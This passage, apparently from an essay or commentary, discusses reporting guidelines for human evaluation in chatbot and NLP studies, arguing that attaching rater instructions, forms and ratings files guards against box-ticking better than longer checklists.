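In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledge that completing their detailed form involves substantial overhead. Mei and colleagues accept that teams in a fast-moving field may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough documentation, but want a basic level of reporting whenever people do the evaluating.

Much of the necessary material exists before anyone writes the paper, because raters need a form to score on and researchers need the individual ratings to calculate a mean. Attaching these files takes far less time than describing them, and a passage like the completed example can cover the rest. Preparing the files for other people, for example by removing names and explaining column headings, takes work, but most of it is needed only once.

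The work a checklist takes also depends on when authors start it. *Preregistering NLP Research* notes that researchers can fill in most of HEDS before a study begins. Some of the chatbot studies lack details that nobody planned to record. Miao and colleagues did not systematically log whether they used free or paid accounts, and they removed a claim about a Chinese-language search because they did not have enough records to support it. Jiang and colleagues did not keep screenshots or exact times. Admitting these gaps is honest and useful, but it cannot replace the missing records.

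The complaint that there are too many guidelines is fair. CHART has 39 subitems, TRIPOD-LLM has 50, REFINE has 44 items and Mei and colleagues propose 20. An author who consulted all four would face 153 entries, many of which overlap or do not apply. Another full guideline for raters and criteria would make this worse. A journal could instead keep the guideline it already uses and ask for the instructions, form, practice items and ratings as attachments. These files would cover many of the items on all four lists.

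Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because an author can write "five trained raters" beside an item on raters and training without describing the training. Citing a guideline is also weak evidence that authors used it carefully. Jiang and colleagues supply a completed CHART checklist, for example, but their abstract gives the guideline the wrong name. Peer review may not catch such problems. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers found an average of three of the nine serious errors that researchers had deliberately put into trial manuscripts.

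Editors can avoid some of this by checking facts that need little judgement. For the completed example, an assistant could confirm that the supplement contains the instructions, that the ratings file has 300 rows and that their mean is 4.2. The assistant could also see whether all three raters scored every answer. This check would take a few minutes and, unlike a tick-box form, would be hard to pass without the underlying material. An expert would still need to judge whether the instructions were clear or the guideline was appropriate.

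A completed checklist can also mislead readers who treat it as a sign of quality. Wang and colleagues state that they did not treat completing CHART as validation of their evaluation framework, and that their high agreement figures do not validate what the raters were measuring. More authors could say this, though readers who see only a guideline's name in the abstract will miss it.

Released ratings offer better protection because others can test the results, as with the mpox study. But a ratings file doesn't show what the original raters thought "accuracy" meant, so readers need the instructions too.
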